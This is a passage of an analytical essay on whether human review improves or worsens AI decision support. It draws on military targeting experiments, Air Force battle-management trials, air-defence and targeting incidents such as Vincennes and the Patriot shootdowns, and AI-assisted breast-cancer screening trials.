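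The comparison also can't rule out automation bias. Suppose 30% of the recommendations from each source are wrong, and participants can't tell which. They approve 90% of the officers' recommendations and 80% of the AI's. They trust the AI less than they trust the officers, but they still approve 80% of its wrong recommendations. To find out how often people catch a targeting system's errors, researchers would have to plant some and count how many people approve.

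The same objection applies to the finding on explanations. According to the abstract, adding "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the AI and the human officers. But a higher approval rate is an improvement only if the additional approvals are mostly for sound strikes. If an explanation led people to approve good and bad recommendations equally often, they would be more willing to use the system but no better at reviewing it.

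The difference between the AI and human sources seems to conflict with the West Point result, in which the source hardly mattered. The stakes may explain the discrepancy, since the gap in the Israeli study was largest when expected civilian harm was high, and the cadets' scenarios involved no such harm. The cadets also saw the aircraft themselves before receiving any advice, while someone approving a strike depends much more on what the source reports.

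A lower approval rate also doesn't mean fewer strikes. In an illustration by Shereshevsky, a traditional process might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. A reviewer who approved 90% of the traditional targets would authorise 90 strikes, while one who approved half of the AI's targets would authorise about 9,000. Adding a sceptical reviewer could therefore lead to fewer strikes than using the AI alone, but still far more than under the traditional process.

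### Advice that people didn't use

In one experiment, officer cadets seemed to take no notice of the AI. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and co-authors, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, had 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy play a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, in which an unknown person appeared. The cadets aimed a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to fire.

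The researchers varied what the person in the clip was holding, such as a rifle or a camera, and the person's clothing or gender. Some clips had no labels, while others had correct or incorrect labels like those of object-recognition software. The trainees' orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, so every clip had a right answer. The labels did not detectably improve or worsen the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees were confident enough in what they could see not to rely on the labels.

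That may have been a sensible way to use this aid. The trainees could see the rifle, so a label saying "rifle" added little, and in the scenario civilians carried weapons too. The trainees needed to know whether the person meant to attack, which the labels didn't address. In the terms of Kong and colleagues' model, the AI's evidence overlapped nearly completely with the trainees' own. An aid that spotted people hidden in a treeline might have had more influence.

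The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. The 81 trainees made 972 decisions. If they made a third of these under each type of labelling and were right about 80% of the time, a difference of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

This experiment measured whether AI helps people. It could not have measured whether people harm the AI's performance, because the simulated software named objects but didn't recommend whether to shoot, so the trainees had no AI decision to make worse.

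An earlier US Army Research Laboratory study did include an AI that recommended a decision. *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (U.S. Army, 2019) describes an online game similar to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players choose each round whether to cooperate with the others or act against them. Players could ask the AI for advice. One version always recommended the best move, while others were designed to make errors, required players to enter information, or gave reasons for their suggestions.

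Players disagreed with the AI in two-thirds of their decisions, regardless of how many errors it made. Those who rated themselves as more familiar with the game used the AI less and did significantly worse. The weakest players were also the most likely to say they trusted the AI, so a questionnaire about trust would have misrepresented their behaviour.

This study came closer than the others to comparing people with an AI-alone baseline, since following the flawless version in every round would have produced the best choices. But the players weren't reviewers, and they had to open the advice themselves, so some of the disagreement came from people who never looked at it. Disagreement also doesn't necessarily mean that players neglected the advice. Someone choosing at random between the game's two moves would disagree with the AI only half the time, so many players were probably following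 a strategy of their own. The players were members of the public playing online, so the study is better evidence about overconfidence in general than about soldiers.

Explanations didn't solve the problem here either. When the AI explained its advice, players who considered themselves familiar with the game became less aware of what was happening in it and were no more likely to agree with the advice. Explanations did raise acceptance in the Israeli experiments, but neither result shows that they lead to better decisions.

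### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has tested AI on a much longer task. In a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software teams spend about two weeks building tools for battle managers, the officers and enlisted staff who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. A larger version, called MASH, combined several of the tools. The table shows what the Air Force has reported.

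| Trial | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Baseline | Errors about as common as people's | Decisions about seven times as fast |
| DASH-2, 2025 | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds | Tested, no accuracy figure reported |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | 48% of plans viable | 97% viable, best tool | No result reported |
| MASH, May 2026 | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | No result reported | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time |
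| DASH, July 2026 | Tested, no figures reported | No result reported | Tested, no figures reported |

No row in the table compares the quality of an AI's plans before and after a person reviewed them, so the trials can't show whether battle managers make the plans better or worse.

In DASH-1, battle managers first worked through a combat scenario without AI and then through similar scenarios with it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the tools responded to more than twice as many problems as the people did and produced three times as many valid solutions. Because everyone worked without AI first, practice probably accounts for some of the sevenfold gain in speed, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

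### Fast plans with subtle errors

In DASH-2, the staff and the AI chose which weapons and aircraft to use against a set of targets. The AI took less than a second per plan, about 400 times as fast as the staff, who took a little over five minutes. But some of the AI's plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, who described the results to reporters, said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. He expected that, for the foreseeable future, a human would still have to check that the plans were viable.

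The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable, describing the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. Both accounts may be right, since people's plans can fail too. If so, Claude's argument for a human check is weaker than it seems. A person whose own plans fail about as often as the AI's may still be good at spotting faults in someone else's plan, but DASH-2 provides no evidence of this, and reviewers are most likely to miss subtle errors.

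Henley also reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. A fix like this between trials could mean that a reviewer who had improved the system's performance now lowers it, because the reviewer would have fewer errors to correct and more valid recommendations to override by mistake.

The software can also produce too many plans for a person to review. In an hour, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or around 300 per problem. At 12 seconds per solution, a reviewer would need an hour for each problem and would get through only eight of the 20 in a full working day. In practice, the software would have to choose a few options to show the reviewer, who would find it hard to correct a bad choice without seeing the rest.

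### The 97% and 48% figures

DASH-3 compared people from the US, Canadian and British forces with AI tools from several software teams on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48% were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid.

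Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

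People and AI tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including figures on missiles and jammers. People forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure. The company behind the best tool had already converted every spreadsheet into a consistent format and translated the written guidance for its software. People did that work, so the developers deserve part of the credit for the 97%. There might not be time for such preparation in a real operation, especially if the information kept changing.

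The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general. If the Air Force had reported only its best crew, the human figure would presumably have been higher than 48%. Choosing the highest score also tends to favour a tool that was partly lucky. The published accounts don't include the other tools' scores, who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which plans came from the AI.

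These caveats make the size of the gap uncertain, but they probably don't eliminate it. War also produces unfamiliar problems under time pressure, so the trial's conditions weren't entirely unfair to people. The battle managers might do far better in familiar situations with their own equipment.

### Would a reviewer have improved the plans?

If a tool really were right 97% of the time, a reviewer who caught half of its errors would improve the results only if they overturned fewer than about 1.5% of its good plans. That would be a demanding standard for people working on unfamiliar problems. But this calculation treats every plan as either good or bad, and battle managers can also edit a plan. A participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. A viable plan might still waste fuel or expose a tanker aircraft,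 and an experienced officer could fix that without changing the number of viable plans.

Commanders also choose among plans. If a crew produces three plans, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable, there is an 86% chance that at least one is viable. A crew that could always recognise a viable plan would therefore choose one 86% of the time, while a crew that chose at random would do so 48% of the time, the same as if it had produced only one plan. The same applies to an AI that offers ten plans, so the reviewer's skill at choosing matters at least as much as the average quality of the options.

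According to Breaking Defense, the trial also covered only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan, generating courses of action, and none of the tools was ready for operational use. Henley reports that people introduced the weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, because the simulation couldn't fully include it. Claude's example of the AI's errors in DASH-2 involved weather, so the 97% may not hold where the weather matters more.

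### The 2026 trials

The Air Force has continued the series, but its published results don't include the missing comparison. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes an air battle manager whose team needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task before receiving the tools. A week later, the team could complete five or six in that time, but it had also had a week's extra practice, and the developers had been changing the software in response to its comments. The volume and quality of the submitted plans rose in the second week, but Henley gives no figures for quality. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions.

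The July trial used harder problems, including changes to the rules of engagement while the crew was working. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that assessed each run as it happened and let participants compare baseline runs with runs using the companies' tools. This comparison again tests whether AI helps people, so it could show augmentation but not synergy.

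The omission makes sense given what the Air Force wants to know. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the unit that hosts the trials, says a human will always be the final decision-maker. If so, the practical question is which tools help the human most. Ohlund uses "human on the loop" to mean that the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and the person makes the final decisions, which is usually still called "human in the loop".

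Even if that rule stays in place, measuring how much the reviewer's final decision improves or worsens the plan would be useful, because the results would show where reviewers need more time, better training or fewer options. The Air Force may already have most of the data, since the software produced its own plans before each crew chose or changed one. Judges who didn't know which plan was which could score the tool's top-ranked plan against the one the crew submitted. This would work only if the tool ranked its plans, because a list of 300 unranked options gives the judges no single AI choice to score.

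## What air-defence and targeting incidents can show

After a disaster, investigators can sometimes compare a system's output with what its crew did, because the equipment may have recorded what it displayed and the crew can testify about what they believed. Establishing what would have happened without the crew is much harder.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that links a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) reconstructs the seven-minute flight from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

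Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had sent books and loose equipment falling in the control room.

| Distance (nautical miles) | What the Aegis data showed | What the crew believed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | A new track from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft share | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
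| 34 | Climbing through 6,000 feet | A supervisor saw a military transponder code and announced a possible F-14 fighter |
| 28 | Climbing through 7,000 feet | The captain planned to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 20 | Climbing through 10,000 feet | The captain held his fire while warnings went unanswered |
| 15 to 10 | Climbing from 11,000 to 13,000 feet | An operator reported that it was descending, and the captain fired |

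A transponder answers coded radio queries so that others can identify the aircraft. Flight 655 answered only in a mode that both civil and military aircraft use. The military code appeared on a separate display. The supervisor had left that display set to the distance of the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there.

The investigators couldn't fully explain the reports of a descent. The operator may have confused altitude with distance, or, as Navy medical specialists suggested, stress may have led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed the reports on without checking his own console, which would have shown the climb. The captain's large screens didn't display altitude. One officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to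 acknowledge it.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

People often cite the USS Vincennes incident as a case in which humans overruled a machine that was right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a comparison of Aegis and Patriot from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, states that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing after take-off.

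The investigation supports only the part about the climb. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The radar operators couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one, and the transponder mode didn't rule out a fighter, so the crew had no correct identification to override. The altitude they had was correct, but an operator misreported it and nobody checked. The case is therefore better evidence of lost information than of the crew wrongly overriding the system.

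Senior officers disagreed about whether the system's data alone would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that a captain who relied only on those data "might not have engaged". Crowe doubted that the errors were decisive. He reasoned that even without the F-14 report, the track would still have been an assumed enemy heading for the ship and ignoring warnings, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal.

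All three were judging what a better-informed captain would have done, not what Aegis would have done without a captain. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis has a mode in which it fires at any track that meets criteria set in advance. In that mode, Aegis would have spared Flight 655 if the criteria required the aircraft to be descending, but would have shot it down if they covered any unidentified aircraft within ten miles.

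A second American ship, USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and also tracked the flight. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless because of its course relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions and past experience. This shows that a crew could read the situation correctly. But Sides wasn't in the gun battle and the aircraft wasn't flying toward it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of stress from the effect of a real difference in danger.

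*Machine Failing* (2024) argues instead that military accidents often come from flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software, and uses Vincennes as one of four case studies. The investigation gives this some support, since Fogarty and Crowe both recommended putting altitude information on the large screens. A different display might have prevented the error without changing who made the decision.

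### The Tornado, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, a person must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

The earlier case involved a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), they had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

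The inquiry found many contributing faults. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was based on weapons from around the world instead of the known Iraqi threat, and was broad enough to include a descending jet. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without the aircrew knowing. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a simpler transponder check, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, so a slower decision would probably have been better.

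The crew accepted the system's mistake, and the system would presumably also have fired in automatic mode. Having a human in the loop therefore didn't improve the result, but it probably didn't make it worse.

It is less clear whether this was automation bias. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which suggests the crew deferred to it too much. But they had no information that contradicted the display, and the silent transponder seemed to confirm it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules.

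### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

The other Patriot shootdown happened after commanders had added a human check. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado was shot down, units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

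In April 2003, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare them. The officer had forgotten, or didn't know, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version, in which operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. The accounts differ on whether the system misclassified a real aircraft or displayed a missile that didn't exist, but in both, people believed the system's report of a missile.

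Without the standby rule, the system could have fired at the same track sooner. The officer's order removed a safeguard but didn't make the result worse than full automation would have. The mechanism here is the officer's confusion about what the system would do next. The officer also trusted the system too much, but that is a separate problem.

After this accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a procedure to work. No more Iraqi missiles happened to come, so the lack of visible harm doesn't show that the rule was safe.

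### Army and Navy habits

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that the Army and Navy created different risks with similar equipment. Army guidance made automatic mode the default for Patriot, while the Navy expected several sailors to assess each Aegis track themselves. Kahn et al. conclude that an organisation's rules and training can create automation bias, and that favouring human judgement doesn't eliminate accidents.

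There is good evidence that training mattered for Patriot. Hawley reports that after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced its crews' training and experience. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that officers had spent 12 years focusing on ballistic missiles and that some of their skills for tracking other aircraft had "atrophied".

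The comparison with the Navy is weaker. It rests on two Patriot accidents and one Aegis accident 15 years earlier, in a different war. The Vincennes crew was also under attack from boats, which could explain their mistakes whatever the Navy had taught them about automation.

### Lavender and the 20-second approvals

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published the main report on Lavender, a system that Israel has used in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described software that marked people as suspected militants. One reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was male, and said people often served as a "rubber stamp". According to the report, the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

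The Israeli military disputed this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

The two sides disagree about what the system decides and how carefully people check it, though they agree that it exists and that people approve the strikes. The officers had direct knowledge, but one officer's estimate of 20 seconds isn't an average for the whole army. Likewise, an official rule requiring independent checks doesn't prove that people carried them out. Approval logs could settle much of the dispute, but Israel has not published them.

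If the officers' account is accurate, the review did almost nothing to catch mistaken identities, and the strikes would have been nearly the same without it. About ten of every 100 recommendations would be wrong, and checking the target's sex would catch only those that named a woman. The 10% figure covers only whether the system picked the right person, not errors about where that person was or how many civilians were nearby.

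This account seems to conflict with the experiments on Israeli military personnel in the previous section, in which participants were more reluctant to approve strikes based on AI. The difference may be due to pressure from commanders waiting for the next target, which participants in an experiment don't face.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran in February 2026, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating (2026) says in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that outdated data were the likely cause. The role of Maven, the Palantir system that the US military used to help select targets, remains in question.

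The strike and the deaths are much better established than AI's role. Published accounts don't settle whether Maven recommended the school, whether anyone reviewed that recommendation, or what a reviewer could see. If the target file still listed the building's earlier use, a person checking the recommendation against that file would have found that they matched. This would be an extreme case of overlapping evidence, in which the reviewer can't correct the system because both rely on the same wrong fact. A recent photograph might have helped the reviewer more than extra time with the file.

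Readers can't tell from the campaign's speed alone how long anyone spent on the school, though critics cite that speed as evidence that people couldn't have checked properly. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that Central Command used Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model inside it, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is one target every 86 seconds, but 50 people working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each.

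Palantir has since changed the system so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. If old data caused the strike, that change addresses the problem more directly than another approval would.

### The Chinese ship

On September 18, 2026, CNN reported that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship during the war because it believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and the resulting intelligence report was "entirely false". Keating recounts that military aircraft were already in the air when somebody discovered the error. One of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war.

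Keating calls this an apparent textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but the published account leaves out how the analyst used AI and what other evidence was available. The AI might have invented the cargo, or the analyst might have misread a correct answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers always passed on claims without explaining the uncertainty, and that AI makes it easier to be confident without knowing where the information came from.

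Something stopped the boarding, so the incident was also a partial success. If a person caught the error, human review failed at one stage but worked at a later one. If newer data or another system exposed the error, the later reviewers deserve less credit.

Early accounts of such incidents can be badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares what Crowe first told the public about Flight 655 with what investigators later found. Crowe had repeated errors made in the control room, saying that the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet when it was climbing and above 9,000 feet.

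### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

People who want a human in the loop often have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. On September 26, 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when a satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles.

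Petrov later said he had not been certain. But he thought a real American attack would begin with far more than five missiles, he knew the warning system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Like the broken leg in Meehl's example, this was information the system lacked, and Petrov used it to override the system correctly.

Without Petrov's review, the system's attack warning would have gone up the chain of command. Other people decided whether to launch Soviet missiles, and they might have doubted the warning too. Petrov certainly removed a serious risk, but nobody can say how likely war would otherwise have been.

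One correct override also can't show how well a person tells false alarms from real attacks. Nuclear attacks are so rare that an officer who dismissed every warning would have been right in 1983 and probably every other time, but that officer would also have dismissed a real attack.

### Why the cases give no rate

| Case | Mechanism it illustrates | Likely result of the system's output alone |
|---|---|---|
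| Vincennes | Lost information under stress | Unknown, because it depends on the firing criteria |
| Tornado | Deference with little time or outside information | The same shootdown |
| F/A-18 | Confusion about the system's mode | A launch at the same false track |
| Lavender, if the officers are right | Deference in hasty approvals | Nearly the same strikes |
| Minab, if old data were the cause | Reviewer and system sharing a wrong fact | The same strike, if the system recommended it |
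| Chinese ship | Possible deference, then a late correction | Unclear, because the AI's own answer is not public |
| Petrov | A correct override using private information | A false warning to superiors |

The Vincennes case is the only one in which people arguably, and reasonably so, did worse than the system's output would have done. In most of the others, people failed to stop an error that the system had made or passed on. These cases are therefore good evidence that adding a human may fail to raise performance, but poor evidence that it lowers performance.

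The accident rate depends heavily on what the accidents are divided by. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements in Iraq, or 18%. The Defense Science Board (2005) points out that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, which gives one wrong shootdown per 20,500 flights. Both figures are correct. Friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very rare mistake could account for a large share of the launches. Neither figure measures how well the reviewers performed, because nobody counted how often crews refused wrong engagements that the system proposed.

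Investigators usually start work after something has gone visibly wrong. The Vincennes inquiry is unusual because it also reports some uneventful encounters. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two were airliners. These figures help explain why the crew expected a military aircraft, but they don't show how many of those encounters nearly ended in a wrong launch. Near misses may come to light only when an accident draws attention to them. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, for example, describes a near miss alongside a shootdown over the Red Sea in December 2024.

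Wrong overrides are even easier to miss, especially in targeting. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 proposed strikes, of which 50 are wrong. They stop 40 of these and approve ten, but they also reject 100 sound proposals. The ten wrong strikes may lead to inquiries, and all ten will look like deference to the system. The 140 rejected proposals, including the 100 sound ones, leave no strike to investigate. Someone who read only the inquiries would conclude that the reviewers trusted the system too much, although they made ten times as many mistakes by rejecting its advice.

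In air defence, some wrong decisions not to fire become visible, because a missile that the crew didn't shoot down may hit something. But even a complete list of accidents wouldn't show how an unsupervised system would have performed. Engineers could estimate that by replaying recorded tracks through the software in automatic mode, much as Waymo simulates what its cars would have done after a driver takes over. They would need to include uneventful days as well as days with accidents, and to decide in advance which firing criteria the unsupervised system would have used.

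## Ways of adding a human that raise accuracy

In most of the experiments and incidents so far, a person saw the AI's answer and decided whether to keep it. An institution can instead hide the AI's answer from the person, send people only some of the cases, or give them evidence that the AI didn't have. Several of these designs are more accurate than ordinary review, but fewer are clearly more accurate than the AI alone.

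### Independent answers and a tiebreak

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a design in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and settles it. Neither person sees the AI's answer, so neither can defer to it or dismiss it.

In a yes-or-no task, the AI's answer loses only if two people independently reject it. If each person is right with probability *h* and all errors are independent, the two people correct a share *c* = *h*² of the AI's errors and overturn a share *w* = (1 − *h*)² of its right answers. They therefore improve on the AI as long as its accuracy is below

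*h*² / (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²).

For people who are right 75% of the time, this break-even point is 90%. One such person deciding alone would be more accurate than the AI only if the AI were right less than 75% of the time.

Real errors are not independent, because a case that misleads one person often misleads another. To see how the design would do in practice, the researchers used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Four came from medicine, three from online reviews, two from misinformation and one from predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, they took the AI's answer and every possible pair of people who had judged the case unaided, and worked out what the tiebreak would have decided. They then compared these results with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice.

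The tiebreak was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The table shows how often the final answer was right when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | Person who sees the AI's advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who had already formed an opinion usually kept it, whether or not the AI was right. The tiebreaker had no earlier answer to defend, so the tiebreak was much worse when the AI was wrong. But the AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements.

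With these averages, the override formula gives a break-even point of about 77% for the tiebreak and 72% for ordinary advice. The AI was right 77% of the time across the datasets, so on average the tiebreak roughly matched the AI alone. The tiebreak narrowed the gap on datasets where people with advice had done worse than the AI, and increased their advantage where they had done better.

The tiebreak took extra work. It needed between 1.20 and 1.49 people per case, depending on the dataset, and the first person had to judge every case without help. Some of the gain may come from having a second person, since the people with AI advice decided alone. The gain also depended heavily on the tiebreaker's skill. People in the least accurate third of participants did 17 points better than they did with AI advice when the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third, but people at every level did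 slightly worse than with advice when the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third. A hospital could therefore give the first reading to junior doctors and keep its senior doctors for the disagreements.

### Independent readers in breast screening

Many European screening programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram, so they can test a similar design by replacing one radiologist with an AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled studies of this arrangement, most of them simulations on past records. Cancer detection was about the same as with two radiologists (ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.05). Recalls may have risen, but the estimate was imprecise (1.12, 0.90 to 1.39).

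One of those studies, a Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD, also estimated how the AI would have done alone. It covered 55,581 examinations.

| Who reads the mammogram | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4.70 | 2.80% |
| AI alone | 4.43 | 1.55% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that AI alone and AI with a radiologist were both non-inferior to two radiologists in detecting cancer, meaning that they were not worse by more than a preset margin. Adding a radiologist to the AI would have found about 15 more cancers but led to about 700 more recalls, or some 46 for each extra cancer. That is probably worthwhile if missing a cancer is as serious as screening programmes assume. However, the AI never ran alone, and the difference of 15 cancers could be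 partly due to chance.

Another variant adds a second human review only when the AI may have caught something the first readers missed. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two or three radiologists first decided without seeing the AI's output. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, a panel of senior readers looked again with the suspicious areas marked. This protects the first decision from automation bias and guards against missed cancers, but it can't correct a needless recall.

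### Letting the AI decide some cases

With *deferral*, the AI decides the cases it handles well and passes the rest to a person. Ideally, it hands over a case whenever the person is more likely to decide it correctly, by enough to justify their time. Agarwal and colleagues used the same reasoning when they recommended dividing X-rays between radiologists and the AI. Under deferral, people can't overrule the AI where it is reliable, because they never see those cases.

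The AI therefore has to identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose it has high confidence scores on 800 of 1,000 cases and refers the other 200 to a person, who would get 80% of any group of cases right.

| | AI accuracy when confident | AI accuracy when unsure | Right answers, AI alone | Right answers, with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative confidence | 98% | 65% | 914 | 944 |
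| Uninformative confidence | 91.4% | 91.4% | 914 | 891 |

The AI is equally accurate overall in both rows, but deferral helps only in the first. Even in that row, deferral would make the results worse if people found the same cases hard. If they got only 60% of the 200 cases right, the total would fall to 904.

In mammography, developers usually implement deferral with two cut-offs. The AI clears women who score below the lower one, recalls those who score above the upper one, and sends the rest to radiologists. Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads* describes one such system. Its developers include an employee of the company that makes it.

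Sossavi and colleagues pooled studies in which the AI sorted the examinations first. Detection was about the same as with ordinary reading (ratio 1.02, 0.98 to 1.07), recalls fell by 11%, and radiologists did 44% to 70% fewer initial readings. Most of these studies also simulated this process on past examinations, using the recorded readings of radiologists who had seen a normal mixture of cases. Radiologists might do better or worse on a stream of difficult ones. Where the AI clears women by itself, nobody can notice a cancer that it misses with high confidence.

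### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, the largest randomised test of changing who reads which cases, assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 but cleared none on its own. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists when the score was 8 or higher. Radiologists recalled women in the top 1% of risk unless the AI had made an obvious mistake. About 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

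*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

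| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found by screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found more cancers with 44% less reading, and nearly all of the additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. Interval cancers did not differ significantly between the groups (ratio 0.88, 0.65 to 1.18), and the result met the trial's standard for being no worse.

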